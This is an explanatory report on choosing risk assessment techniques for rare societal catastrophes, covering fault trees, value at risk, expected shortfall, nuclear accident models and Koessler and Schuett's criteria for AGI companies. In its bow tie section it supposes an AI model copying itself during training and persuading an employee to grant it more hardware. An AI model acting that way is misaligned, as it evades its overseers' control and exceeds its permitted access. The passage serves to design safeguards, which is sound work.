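# How to choose risk assessment techniques for rare, society-wide catastrophes

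## What are risk techniques, and what does choosing one involve?

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then judging whether that is acceptable. Risk assessors use risk techniques, which are defined procedures for finding, analysing or judging risks. A checklist is a risk technique. So is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Dozens of techniques are in common use, and most came from engineering, where the concern was equipment failure, such as a pump stopping or a part breaking.

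A severe pandemic, a large reactor accident, a collapse of the banking system or a disaster involving an AI system would harm society as a whole. Such events are improbable in any given year, and some have no precedent. Anyone assessing one has to choose among techniques built for other purposes. The choice matters because the results will omit any harm that the technique's procedure doesn't cover.

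### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

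Suppose a grocer's delivery van has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a scraped bumper, which costs £500, and a 1 in 200 chance of skidding on ice and being scrapped, which costs £10,000. A common shorthand defines risk as probability times consequence, which gives £50 a year for both scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick thought this shorthand misleading because multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they preferred "probability *and* consequence". The grocer can pay for a bumper with cash from the till, but losing the van might end the delivery business.

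With many scenarios, multiplying each one's probability by its damage and adding the results gives the average loss. Kaplan and Garrick also objected to this, because they saw risk as a curve that a single number cannot represent. To draw the curve, an analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. If the grocer's two accidents never fall in the same year, the chance of losing at least £10,000 is 0.5% and the chance of losing at least £500 is 10.5%. The tail is the end of the curve with the largest and rarest losses. It includes low-probability, high-impact events, which are unlikely in a given period but would do very great harm.

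The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now uses the same three questions, but it added the one about likelihood later. According to *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, an NRC page for the general public, the commission traditionally asked only what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. The page also gives an example of combining likelihood and consequence into a single rating. A large meteor striking a house would be devastating, but the NRC rates the risk as low because the probability is so small. That rating is sensible for a householder, but for someone who studies improbable disasters, it hides how severe the consequences would be.

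Kaplan and Garrick make two further points that apply to events that have never happened. First, they distinguish frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. Suppose someone is about to draw one coupon blindfold from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The confidence that the number will be 632 or lower is, by agreement, a probability of 0.632, and people can compare that feeling with their confidence in an event that will occur once or not at all. Second, critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that they feared the scenarios it listed less than the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this and added a category called "other", with its own probability. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it turns a vague unease into a question about evidence.

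### Business risk and societal risk

The three questions do not specify whose losses count. The most general guideline on the subject is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its current edition, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The guideline covers risks that organisations face, so the objectives are theirs. Business risk, in this sense, is the possibility of loss to an organisation or its objectives. For the grocer, these losses include the van, the spoiled orders, a higher insurance premium and perhaps a fine.

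If the van hits a pedestrian, the injury is a loss to the pedestrian even if the grocer pays nothing. Societal risk is the possibility of harm to people at large, whether or not the organisation that causes it bears the loss.

Some authorities use "societal risk" more narrowly. In *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reserves the term for concern about multiple deaths in a single event. IEC 31010, an international catalogue of risk techniques that Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), explains why mass casualties are treated separately. If a dam fails, it notes, multiplying one resident's risk by the number of residents usually fails to capture the true impact, because the deaths happen together. Analysts therefore plot how often an event occurs against how many people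 it harms.

Koessler and Schuett (2023) use the wide sense in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. The two researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, searched other industries for techniques that AI developers could borrow. Their paper contains the fullest published set of criteria for choosing techniques for catastrophes. It loosely defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

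The standards may move in this direction. ISO lists a group on societal risk management within its risk committee. The committee is also revising its general guideline, *Risk management*, and the comment period on the draft third edition has closed.

### The three steps of an assessment

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, and most later writers follow it.

**Risk identification** means finding what could go wrong. The grocer lists worn tyres, the hill that ices over in January, a driver in a hurry, and children crossing near the school at three o'clock.

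**Risk analysis** means working out causes, likelihood and consequences. The grocer asks why the driver is in a hurry, perhaps because the shop promises delivery within the hour. He also asks how often the van has had a near miss outside the school, and what a collision would do at 20 miles an hour compared with 30. Finally, he checks whether the controls work. Controls are any measures that keep the risk down, such as winter tyres.

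**Risk evaluation** means judging whether the risk is acceptable. The grocer may accept scraped bumpers but not the risk during the school run. Rerouting the van would be risk treatment, which comes afterwards.

In the 2019 edition of the catalogue, IEC's *Risk management*, assessors evaluate risks by comparing them with the organisation's objectives and performance thresholds. A grocer with good insurance and narrow objectives could follow that procedure and still accept the risk of the school run.

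### The families of techniques

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the catalogue jointly with ISO. IEC's committee on dependability prepared the text, which is fitting because most of the techniques, as IEC acknowledges, originated in the technical domain. The catalogue groups the techniques into ten families by their main use.

| Family | What it is for | An example |
|---|---|---|
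| Eliciting views | Gathering judgements from experts and others with a stake | Delphi technique: a series of questionnaires |
| Identifying risk | Finding hazards and other things that could go wrong | Checklist: a list drawn from experience or from a model |
| Tracing causes | Finding the sources and drivers of a risk | Fishbone diagram: causes branching off an unwanted event |
| Analysing controls | Checking whether safeguards work | Bow tie: paths from causes through an event to its outcomes, with the safeguards marked |
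| Consequences and likelihood | Estimating how bad and how probable | Fault tree: combinations of failures that lead to an accident |
| Dependencies and interactions | Showing how events affect one another | Cross-impact analysis: how one event changes the probability of others |
| Measuring risk | Expressing a risk as a figure | Value at risk: a loss threshold for an investment portfolio at a chosen probability |
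| Evaluating significance | Judging whether a risk is tolerable, or ranking it | F–N diagram: frequency against number of people harmed |
| Selecting between options | Comparing courses of action | Cost/benefit analysis |
| Recording and reporting | Keeping and communicating results | Risk matrix: a grid of likelihood and consequence |

The categories overlap. IEC lists the risk matrix under reporting but also marks it as a way to evaluate risks, and Koessler and Schuett treat it as an evaluation technique.

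### What IEC 31010 covers, and how it sorts techniques

According to IEC, the techniques in its catalogue apply best to situations of moderate complexity where some information exists. In familiar situations, an organisation can follow established rules and earlier assessments. For very novel or complex issues, with high uncertainty and little experience to draw on, IEC warns that conventional techniques of analysis "might not be useful or meaningful". The same applies when the people affected hold strongly divergent views. In such cases, IEC advises using several techniques, accepting that the understanding they give is partial, and then making a judgement in the light of organisational and societal values.

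A society-wide catastrophe without precedent is among the most difficult cases. The catalogue is still relevant, because IEC lists recognizing risks with extreme outcomes among the uses of its techniques. But in the full text that Standards Malaysia adopted, IEC acknowledges that it left out techniques for dealing with extreme values, and that most of the techniques it describes assume someone can first identify the risk or its source.

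On selection, the drafters give no verdict on how well any technique performs in any circumstance. They ask the assessor to consider ten things:

- the purpose of the assessment
- the needs of stakeholders
- legal, regulatory and contractual requirements
- the operating environment
- the importance of the decision
- any decision criteria already fixed
- the time available
- the information available
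- the complexity of the situation
- the expertise on hand

More important decisions are worth using more techniques for. Quantitative techniques generally need good data, but the rigour of attempting a calculation can improve understanding even when the answer remains uncertain.

They then describe each technique by eight characteristics. The entries for the bow tie and for cross-impact analysis give an idea of the result.

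| Characteristic | Bow tie | Cross-impact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Analyse and describe risk, analyse controls | Analyse likelihood and cause |
| Scope | Project or department, equipment or process | Any |
| Time horizon | Short to medium | Short to medium |
| Decision level | Any | Any |
| Starting data needed | Low | Low to high |
| Specialist expertise | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
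| Qualitative or quantitative | Qualitative or semi-quantitative | Quantitative |
| Effort | Low | Medium to high |

These entries would help a manager with a fixed budget and a deadline more than someone assessing a catastrophe. The widest scope on the scale is the organisation, and none of the eight characteristics concerns whose losses a technique counts or whether it keeps rare events in the analysis. An assessor who cares about those things has to add their own tests for them.

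### How Koessler and Schuett made their selection

Koessler and Schuett used such tests in a paper for companies whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI systems that match or exceed humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They criticized an earlier review of techniques for AI catastrophes partly because its authors had not explained how they chose the techniques.

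They started from IEC 31010 and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, using guidelines from international agencies, textbooks and conversations with risk managers. They chose these four industries for their long tradition of risk assessment, and safety is also critical in all of them except finance. The search found more than 100 techniques, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones. They excluded methods developed specifically for AI, such as tests of a model for dangerous capabilities, and established methods from information security. They said the borrowed techniques would not be sufficient.

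Their four exclusion criteria remove techniques from consideration, and their priority criteria rank some of the remaining techniques above others.

A catastrophe affects society as a whole as well as the organisation that causes it, so a technique must apply to societal risks and not only business risks.

Koessler and Schuett cite several expert surveys for the view that catastrophic risks from AI are low-probability, high-impact events. A technique that neglects tail risks would miss such events.

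*Routine human tasks.* Aviation, nuclear plants and biological laboratories use techniques to make sure people perform repetitive tasks reliably. Koessler and Schuett could not think of a routine task at an AGI company that would lead to catastrophe if an employee got it wrong. They would reconsider if, for example, staff began overseeing a dangerous system.

*Hardware reliability.* Many techniques from aviation and nuclear power derive a system's risk from the ways its parts can fail. Koessler and Schuett assume that hardware failures matter much less for AI catastrophes. They accept that most of these techniques can be applied to other things, but doubt that they suit systems and risks as complex as those of AI, so they excluded many, but not all, of them. Here too, they list conditions for reconsidering the excluded techniques, such as AI systems becoming part of critical infrastructure.

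The reasons based on rarity and harm to society apply to any catastrophe this report covers. The arguments about routine tasks and hardware are based on AI companies in 2023, so an assessor at a nuclear plant could not simply adopt them.

Three priority criteria then favour some of the remaining techniques over others. The first is whether a technique can examine complex interactions between events, because technical, economic, political and societal factors all contribute to AI catastrophes and affect one another. Koessler and Schuett considered this important enough to add a technique missing from IEC 31010, system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the controls in a complex system can fail to have their intended effect. The second is whether a technique combines viewpoints. The risks are too complex for any one person to know enough, so an assessment may need economists as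 well as engineers, or managers as well as researchers. The third is whether a technique gives clarity about future developments, because catastrophic risks from AI are highly uncertain. Such catastrophes have never happened and, according to Koessler and Schuett, most likely will not happen twice.

They also mildly preferred qualitative techniques, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may be especially hard to quantify. But they think people should at least attempt numbers, which can make a concern concrete and risks easier to compare, so they kept some quantitative techniques. For variety, they chose one technique to represent each group of very similar ones, which left them with ten.

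## Why can a method that protects a company overlook harm to society?

A company cannot lose more than it has. If an accident does harm worth L and the company is worth W, the company's own loss is whichever amount is smaller, written min(L, W). If the accident has a probability p each year, the two expected losses are:

Company: p × min(L, W)

Society: p × L

If a company worth $20 billion has a product with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm, the company's expected loss is $2 million a year, because its shareholders can lose no more than the $20 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, 500 times as much. The company's figure would still be $2 million if the harm were only $20 billion. An analyst who reports $2 million has correctly calculated the shareholders' expected loss.

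Now suppose the company's engineers propose a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the probability of a catastrophe. It would reduce expected losses by $1 million a year for the company and $500 million a year for society. The company would lose money by adopting the safeguard, even though the benefit to society is ten times what the safeguard costs.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

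Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) noted that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a party that might cause an accident spends x on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), which would do harm l. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)l, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the party must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But if its assets y are smaller than l, and it cares only about its average loss, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. Extra care then reduces the party's expected loss by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the party takes too little care. It will also take up activities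 that it should avoid, because it compares their benefit with x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)l. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less than proper care. This gives the company a strong reason to take proper care, since doing so removes its liability. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its expected loss can be even smaller than p × min(L, W). The rule also requires a court to know what proper care would have been, which is difficult with a new technology.

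Shavell considered several ways to make a company take into account the losses it would otherwise ignore. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay a premium that reflects the whole expected harm. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, a fully insured company has little reason to be careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this trade-off further. Governments could also require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some companies that could afford to pay for the expected harm. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on the company's wealth, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

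### Business impact analysis

Organisations use business impact analysis to identify the activities they most need to keep running. The analyst lists the activities and asks managers what each one depends on, such as staff, suppliers, computers and buildings. The managers estimate how much damage would build up if each activity stopped for an hour, a day or a week. They then decide how long a stoppage the organisation could tolerate for each activity, and set a shorter target for restarting it. The organisation makes backup arrangements for the most urgent activities first.

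Suppose a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses goes through this exercise. The managers find that samples spoil if the freezers are off for six hours, so they buy a second generator. They would also include an escaped virus in the analysis, but they would record it as several months of closure, some cancelled contracts and a legal bill. They would count the people who caught the virus only if those people worked at the laboratory or sued it.

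Koessler and Schuett excluded business impact analysis because it does not consider harm to the organisation's surroundings "for their own sake". They did not fault it for neglecting rare events. An analyst can start from a stoppage without asking how likely it was, so a once-in-1,000-years flood can receive as much attention as a burst pipe.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is a measure from finance. In 1996, the manual for RiskMetrics, a widely used method for measuring market risk, defined it as the maximum potential change in a portfolio's value "with a given probability over a pre-set horizon". *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question*, a 2021 paper on the measure, quotes this definition. The word "maximum" is easy to misread, because losses can exceed the value at risk. To calculate it, an analyst does four things:

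1. Choose a period, such as a day or a year, and a confidence level, such as 99%.
2. Estimate the distribution of gains and losses over that period, using past prices, a formula or a simulation.
3. Put the outcomes in order from best to worst.
4. Read off the loss that separates the best 99% from the worst 1%.

If X is the loss, the 99% value at risk is the smallest amount v for which P(X > v) ≤ 0.01. Expected shortfall is the average of all losses in the worst 1% of cases.

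Suppose the $20 billion company faces 10,000 equally likely outcomes next year. In 9,900 of them, its largest loss is $100 million. In another 99, it loses $200 million. In the last one, the catastrophe happens. The 99% value at risk is $100 million however large the catastrophe is, because it is the 9,900th loss, counting up from the smallest. The 99% expected shortfall is the average of the 100 worst losses, (99 × $200 million + the catastrophic loss) ÷ 100. Expected shortfall therefore depends on whether the analyst enters the company's loss in the catastrophe or society's.

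| Measure | Catastrophe entered as $20 billion, the company's loss | Catastrophe entered as $10 trillion, society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% value at risk | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $398 million | $100.2 billion |

An analyst can therefore make two mistakes that are easy to confuse, and correcting one does not correct the other. The first is to count the wrong losses, for example by calculating expected shortfall from the company's accounts and reporting $398 million. The second is to ignore the tail, for example by entering the full $10 trillion but then reporting value at risk.

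Koessler and Schuett rejected value at risk on both grounds, but rejected expected shortfall only because it is limited to financial losses.

Raising the confidence level to 99.995% would make value at risk equal the catastrophic loss in this example. But the analyst would then need to know the size of losses that occur less than once in 10,000 years, and Koessler and Schuett note that value-at-risk calculations for the tails are often unstable.

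### The losses of August 2007

Expected shortfall includes rare losses only if the distribution used to calculate it contains them. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its Global Equity Opportunities fund, which traded shares using mathematical models, had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the usual size of a fluctuation. According to Khandani and Lo, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds of this kind had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

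In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often a day with a loss 25 standard deviations from the average should occur if losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| 2 | One trading day in 44 |
| 3 | One trading day in 741 |
| 5 | One day in about 13,900 years |
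| 7 | One day in about 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | One day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Commentators at the time had estimated that such an event would happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd and his co-authors suggested that the banks were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

A defender of the banks might reply that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than the bell curve implies. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, a one-day loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but something a bank could plan for. Dowd and colleagues called the fat-tails argument "true but irrelevant", because even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than the bell curve's would still be negligible, but some fat-tailed distributions, including this one, raise the probability by far more than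 that.

The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal, and an extreme loss is evidence about which curve is right. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event, a move of 10 standard deviations. The bell curve gives such an event a probability of about 1 in 10²³. Suppose someone started out a million to one in favour of the bell curve over a curve that gave the event a probability of 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on new evidence, that person should end up more than a trillion to one against the bell curve.

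A risk model can pass routine checks even if it assumes the wrong distribution. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested the RiskMetrics model, which assumes a bell curve, on about 1,000 days of prices for 30 large American companies. Fat tails made little difference to value at risk at the 95% level, which helps explain why users were satisfied with the model, but it underestimated the risk at higher levels.

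These days probably weren't independent of each other, which makes several in a row easier to explain. Goldman Sachs (2007) blamed overlapping trades, a surge in volatility and rising correlations. Funds that hold the same shares can all lose money when one of them sells.

The losses of 2007 are good evidence about the tail, but not about the other fault, overlooking harm to society. They fell on the fund and its investors, whose losses Goldman's models were meant to count.

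### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The Basel Committee, an international forum of banking supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall. A second consultation paper with the same title (2013) explained that value at risk could not capture tail risk, and that the rules relying on it had given banks an incentive to take on more tail risk. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a market crash that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening within the period. The bank collects the premiums now, but its required capital hardly changes because the possible payout lies beyond value at risk's 99% cutoff.

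The committee also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. Under a bell curve, the old and new measures are almost identical, since the 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. They differ more when the tail is fat. The committee expected the new measure to be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. That is useful to a bank that has to hold capital against the figure, but probably less welcome to someone studying catastrophes, who is looking for those outliers. In the example with 10,000 versions of next year, a 97.5% expected shortfall averages the worst 250 outcomes, so a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $40 billion to the figure, compared with $100 billion at 99%.

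The committee adopted expected shortfall in its standards of January 2016. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* (2017), banks had held far too little capital against their trading before the financial crisis. Value at risk was only part of the reason. Banks had based their figures on recent, calm markets, and the rules assumed that banks could sell or hedge any trading position within 10 days. Expected shortfall would also have been too low if banks had calculated it from the same calm years, so the committee required them to use a period of severe stress.

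Ten years later, few trading desks use the internal models for which the committee chose expected shortfall. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that temporary relief granted in June had done little to encourage their use in Europe. Wilkes (2026) found in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect only a small increase from the latest reform. Banks without approved models use a standard formula, and in 2013 the committee planned to set that formula's risk weights with an expected-shortfall method too.

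The reform that introduced expected shortfall changed how banks measure extreme losses, but the measure still covers only what a bank would lose on its investments. Regulators want banks to hold capital because a banking collapse harms everyone, yet expected shortfall doesn't include harm such as the jobs that would disappear if the bank failed.

### Does the scope belong to the technique or to the inputs?

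One objection to excluding expected shortfall as a financial technique is that the calculation works equally well on deaths, so the limitation seems to lie in the numbers that banks enter. Economists already apply the mathematics of financial risk to deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if the average number of deaths is the same but the distribution is more spread out. The underlying idea comes from economic work on risk in general.

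The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a thought experiment about three environmental problems with the same expected number of deaths. Both financial measures can be applied to it.

| Problem | Expected deaths | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 deaths for certain | 200 | 200 | 200 |

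Value at risk misses the worst problem even though the analyst is now counting lives, because it ignores how large the losses are beyond its cutoff. Expected shortfall ranks that problem first, which agrees with Sunstein's view. The objection therefore succeeds for expected shortfall, and Koessler and Schuett's reason for excluding that measure is weak.

Whether society should give the first problem priority is a separate question. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. In one 1983 study, at least 70% of participants preferred a gamble with lives to a certain loss. These choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to a disaster that kills millions. But they show that ranking risks by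 expected shortfall involves a value judgement that others may reject.

The objection is less convincing for business impact analysis, because the procedure consists of questions about the organisation. A government could ask the managers of hospitals and water supplies similar questions, and the answers would help it estimate how long the public could do without those services. But it would have to rewrite the questions, and it would still be studying interrupted services more than deaths.

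There is a similar dispute about the standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that ISO 31000 is mainly about organisational risk and is less relevant to advanced AI, which could harm society at large as well as the developer. The paper contrasts this standard with ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many product-safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and doesn't mention objectives.

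A defender of ISO 31000 could answer that nothing prevents a company from making public safety one of its objectives. The IEC catalogue partly supports this answer, since it instructs assessors to define which types of consequence they will include, understand the wider societal context, and consider the views of people with a stake in the outcome.

But this leaves the choice with the organisation, and Shavell's model explains why a company may count only its own losses. If the company in the first example counts the full $10 trillion, its project looks $998 million a year worse and its shareholders gain nothing. Touzet and colleagues are therefore right that the standard is a poor default for societal risk, although a company that wanted to count the public's losses could still follow it. A regulator that wants those losses counted has to specify them in its own rules, including deaths and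 damage the company would never pay for.

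## Why do methods from hardware reliability struggle with society-wide catastrophes?

Hardware-reliability techniques struggle with society-wide catastrophes because an engineer can only add up the failures she has thought of, and she needs to know how often each one happens. Unlike business impact analysis, these techniques can count anyone's losses, so she can write "ten thousand people die" at the top of a fault tree as easily as "the production line stops".

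### How engineers trace a failure

Suppose a chemical factory cools a storage tank by pumping water around it. Either of two pumps can supply enough water, and all of it passes through a single valve. If the cooling stops, the tank overheats and may release toxic gas over the nearby town.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each part of a system can fail, such as a pump leaking or not starting, along with the causes and effects. Many engineers also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. A dripping seal might score 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 and so rank above a stuck valve that releases toxic gas into the town, which scores 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies here too, and the 10-point scale makes the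 problem worse, because a release that kills 10 people and one that kills 10,000 may both score 10 for severity.

FMEA takes failures one at a time, so it can miss accidents that need two failures together. A fault tree includes these combinations. The engineer starts with the unwanted event, "no cooling", and works backwards. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures that are each sufficient. Here, cooling stops if both pumps fail OR the valve fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, and the valve fails 1 time in 100,000, the probability is:

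P(no cooling) ≈ (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/100,000 = 1.1 in 100,000

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and a power cut could stop both. The engineer can also use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event. Here, these are the failure of both pumps and the failure of the valve alone. The valve accounts for about 91% of the risk, so buying better pumps would reduce the risk very little.

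An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. An example in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* begins with a reactor that has lost its normal supply of cooling water. Five other systems might replace it. One is a pump that engineers intended for a different job, and it provides enough water only 5% of the time. The core suffers damage only if all five systems fail:

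0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 0.003

This is a 0.3% chance of core damage each time the normal supply fails. An analyst multiplies it by the number of supply failures per year to get a yearly rate.

A bow tie diagram joins the two trees. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the analyst marks the safeguards along each path. Koessler and Schuett use the example of an AI model that copies itself during training. One cause might be that the model persuades an employee to give it access to more hardware, and requiring two people to approve access might prevent this. One consequence is that nobody knows whether they have found all the copies, so the company might install software to detect them. More detailed diagrams also show what could weaken a safeguard, and the audits, training and maintenance that keep it working.

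Koessler and Schuett kept the bow tie method but excluded FMEA, fault trees and event trees. They valued the bow tie's focus on safeguards, although they acknowledged that it ignores interactions between causes and often records what people already know.

### The missing branch

Now suppose the engineer has overlooked that maintenance crews sometimes forget to refill the cooling pipes, so that 1 time in 1,000 there is no water to pump. The true probability of losing cooling is about 101 in 100,000, roughly 92 times her estimate. She could check every calculation in her tree without finding the mistake. Her priorities are also wrong, because a perfect valve would remove 91% of the risk in her tree but only 1% of the real risk.

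*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. The full tree sorted the reasons a car won't start into seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants saw either this tree or a version with three branches removed, then imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems".

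| Tree shown | Cases assigned to "all other problems" | Cases that belonged there, judging by the full-tree group |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8 | 8 |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14 | 47 |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 23 | 61 |

Experienced mechanics did better, but they still assigned only about half as many cases to the category as they should have.

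Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, whether people made this error because they trusted the tree to be complete, and found that such trust explained none of it. The main reason was that people did not think of causes missing from the page. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to sometimes added to the error. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, but they too failed to adjust completely.

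Given these results, people will probably assign too low a probability to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The participants had all heard of car batteries and could have remembered them with a little effort. With an unprecedented catastrophe, the missing cause may be one that nobody knows about.

### Predicted and actual nuclear accidents

Nuclear power provides a test of these methods because engineers have used trees to model reactors since the 1970s, and several reactors have had serious accidents. A full model of this kind, called a probabilistic risk assessment, usually estimates the rate of core damage, meaning fuel damage severe enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escapes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, compared the models' estimates with the accident record.

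| Source of the estimate | Core damage events per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| World accident record | 100 to 2,000 |
| American record, with one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | About 300, with a plausible range of 10 to 800 |
| Models of operating American plants | 4 to 100 |
| Models of new designs | 0.04 to 2 |

Siu and colleagues consider the world figures too crude for regulation. Dividing accidents by years of operation treats all reactors as identical, although their designs, sites and safety rules differ. The highest figure also counts the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 as three independent accidents, although the same tsunami struck all of them. Operators have also improved their plants since the earlier accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* adds that most of the damage happened in the industry's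 early years, and much of it at experimental reactors.

A rough calculation shows how much these objections might explain. The American models average about 50 core damage events per million reactor-years. At that rate, the world's 15,400 reactor-years up to about 2012 should have produced 0.8 accidents. One of the counts that Siu and colleagues cite includes four if Fukushima is counted once: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent, the chance of four or more is below 1%. But American models from the mid-1990s, before many improvements, gave about 100 events per million reactor-years, which raises the chance to about 7%. The American record alone, at 3,840 reactor-years, is too short to contradict the models, since even at the lower rate the chance of at least one accident in that time was 17%.

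The models therefore probably underestimate the risk from the world's reactors as a whole, but the record is not enough to determine by how much. Some of the difference may come from applying American estimates to foreign plants.

If the models underestimate risk, the failure rates for individual parts are probably not the main reason. NRC studies found that the rates at which components failed in operation generally agreed with those in the models. It is harder to check whether the models leave out scenarios. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analyzed that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant only briefly, and analysts developed detailed fire models afterwards. In 1990, a French study found that core damage could be about as likely while a reactor was shut down or at low power as at full power, which led the NRC to commission similar studies of two American plants. Siu and colleagues acknowledge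 that analysts typically don't put a number on "unknown unknowns".

In *Background information*, a collection of workshop papers from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), the engineer Kröger suspected that the structure of the models was also too limited. Standard models follow straight chains of causes, treat the plant's behaviour as the sum of its parts' behaviour, and treat the plant as isolated from its surroundings. These simplifications may fail in a severe accident.

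The most recent estimate comes from Duffey and Zio's *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024). They reasoned that whether the trouble starts with a flood, a storm or a cyberattack, the danger is that the plant loses power, nobody restores it, and the core overheats. So instead of trying to list every cause, they used data on severe power losses, including some outside the nuclear industry. They estimated a probability of core damage two to two hundred times higher than in recent formal assessments. This is a useful way around the missing-branch problem, because the estimate can include causes nobody has thought of, as long as they cut the power. But the result is another model's estimate, which they call an order-of-magnitude figure, and power losses elsewhere may be a poor guide to nuclear plants with several backup systems.

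*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) recommends using statistics from experience alongside the models, because the models are least reliable when used to estimate overall risk. The paper uses precursors, incidents that could have led to core damage, because they are much more common than core damage itself.

### Pandemics, wars and AI

The engineer at the chemical factory assumed that the cooling system divides into parts, that she knew how each part could fail, that someone had tested similar parts, and that the design would stay the same. Reactors roughly meet these conditions, yet the models still seem to have missed important accidents. Other sources of catastrophe meet fewer of the conditions.

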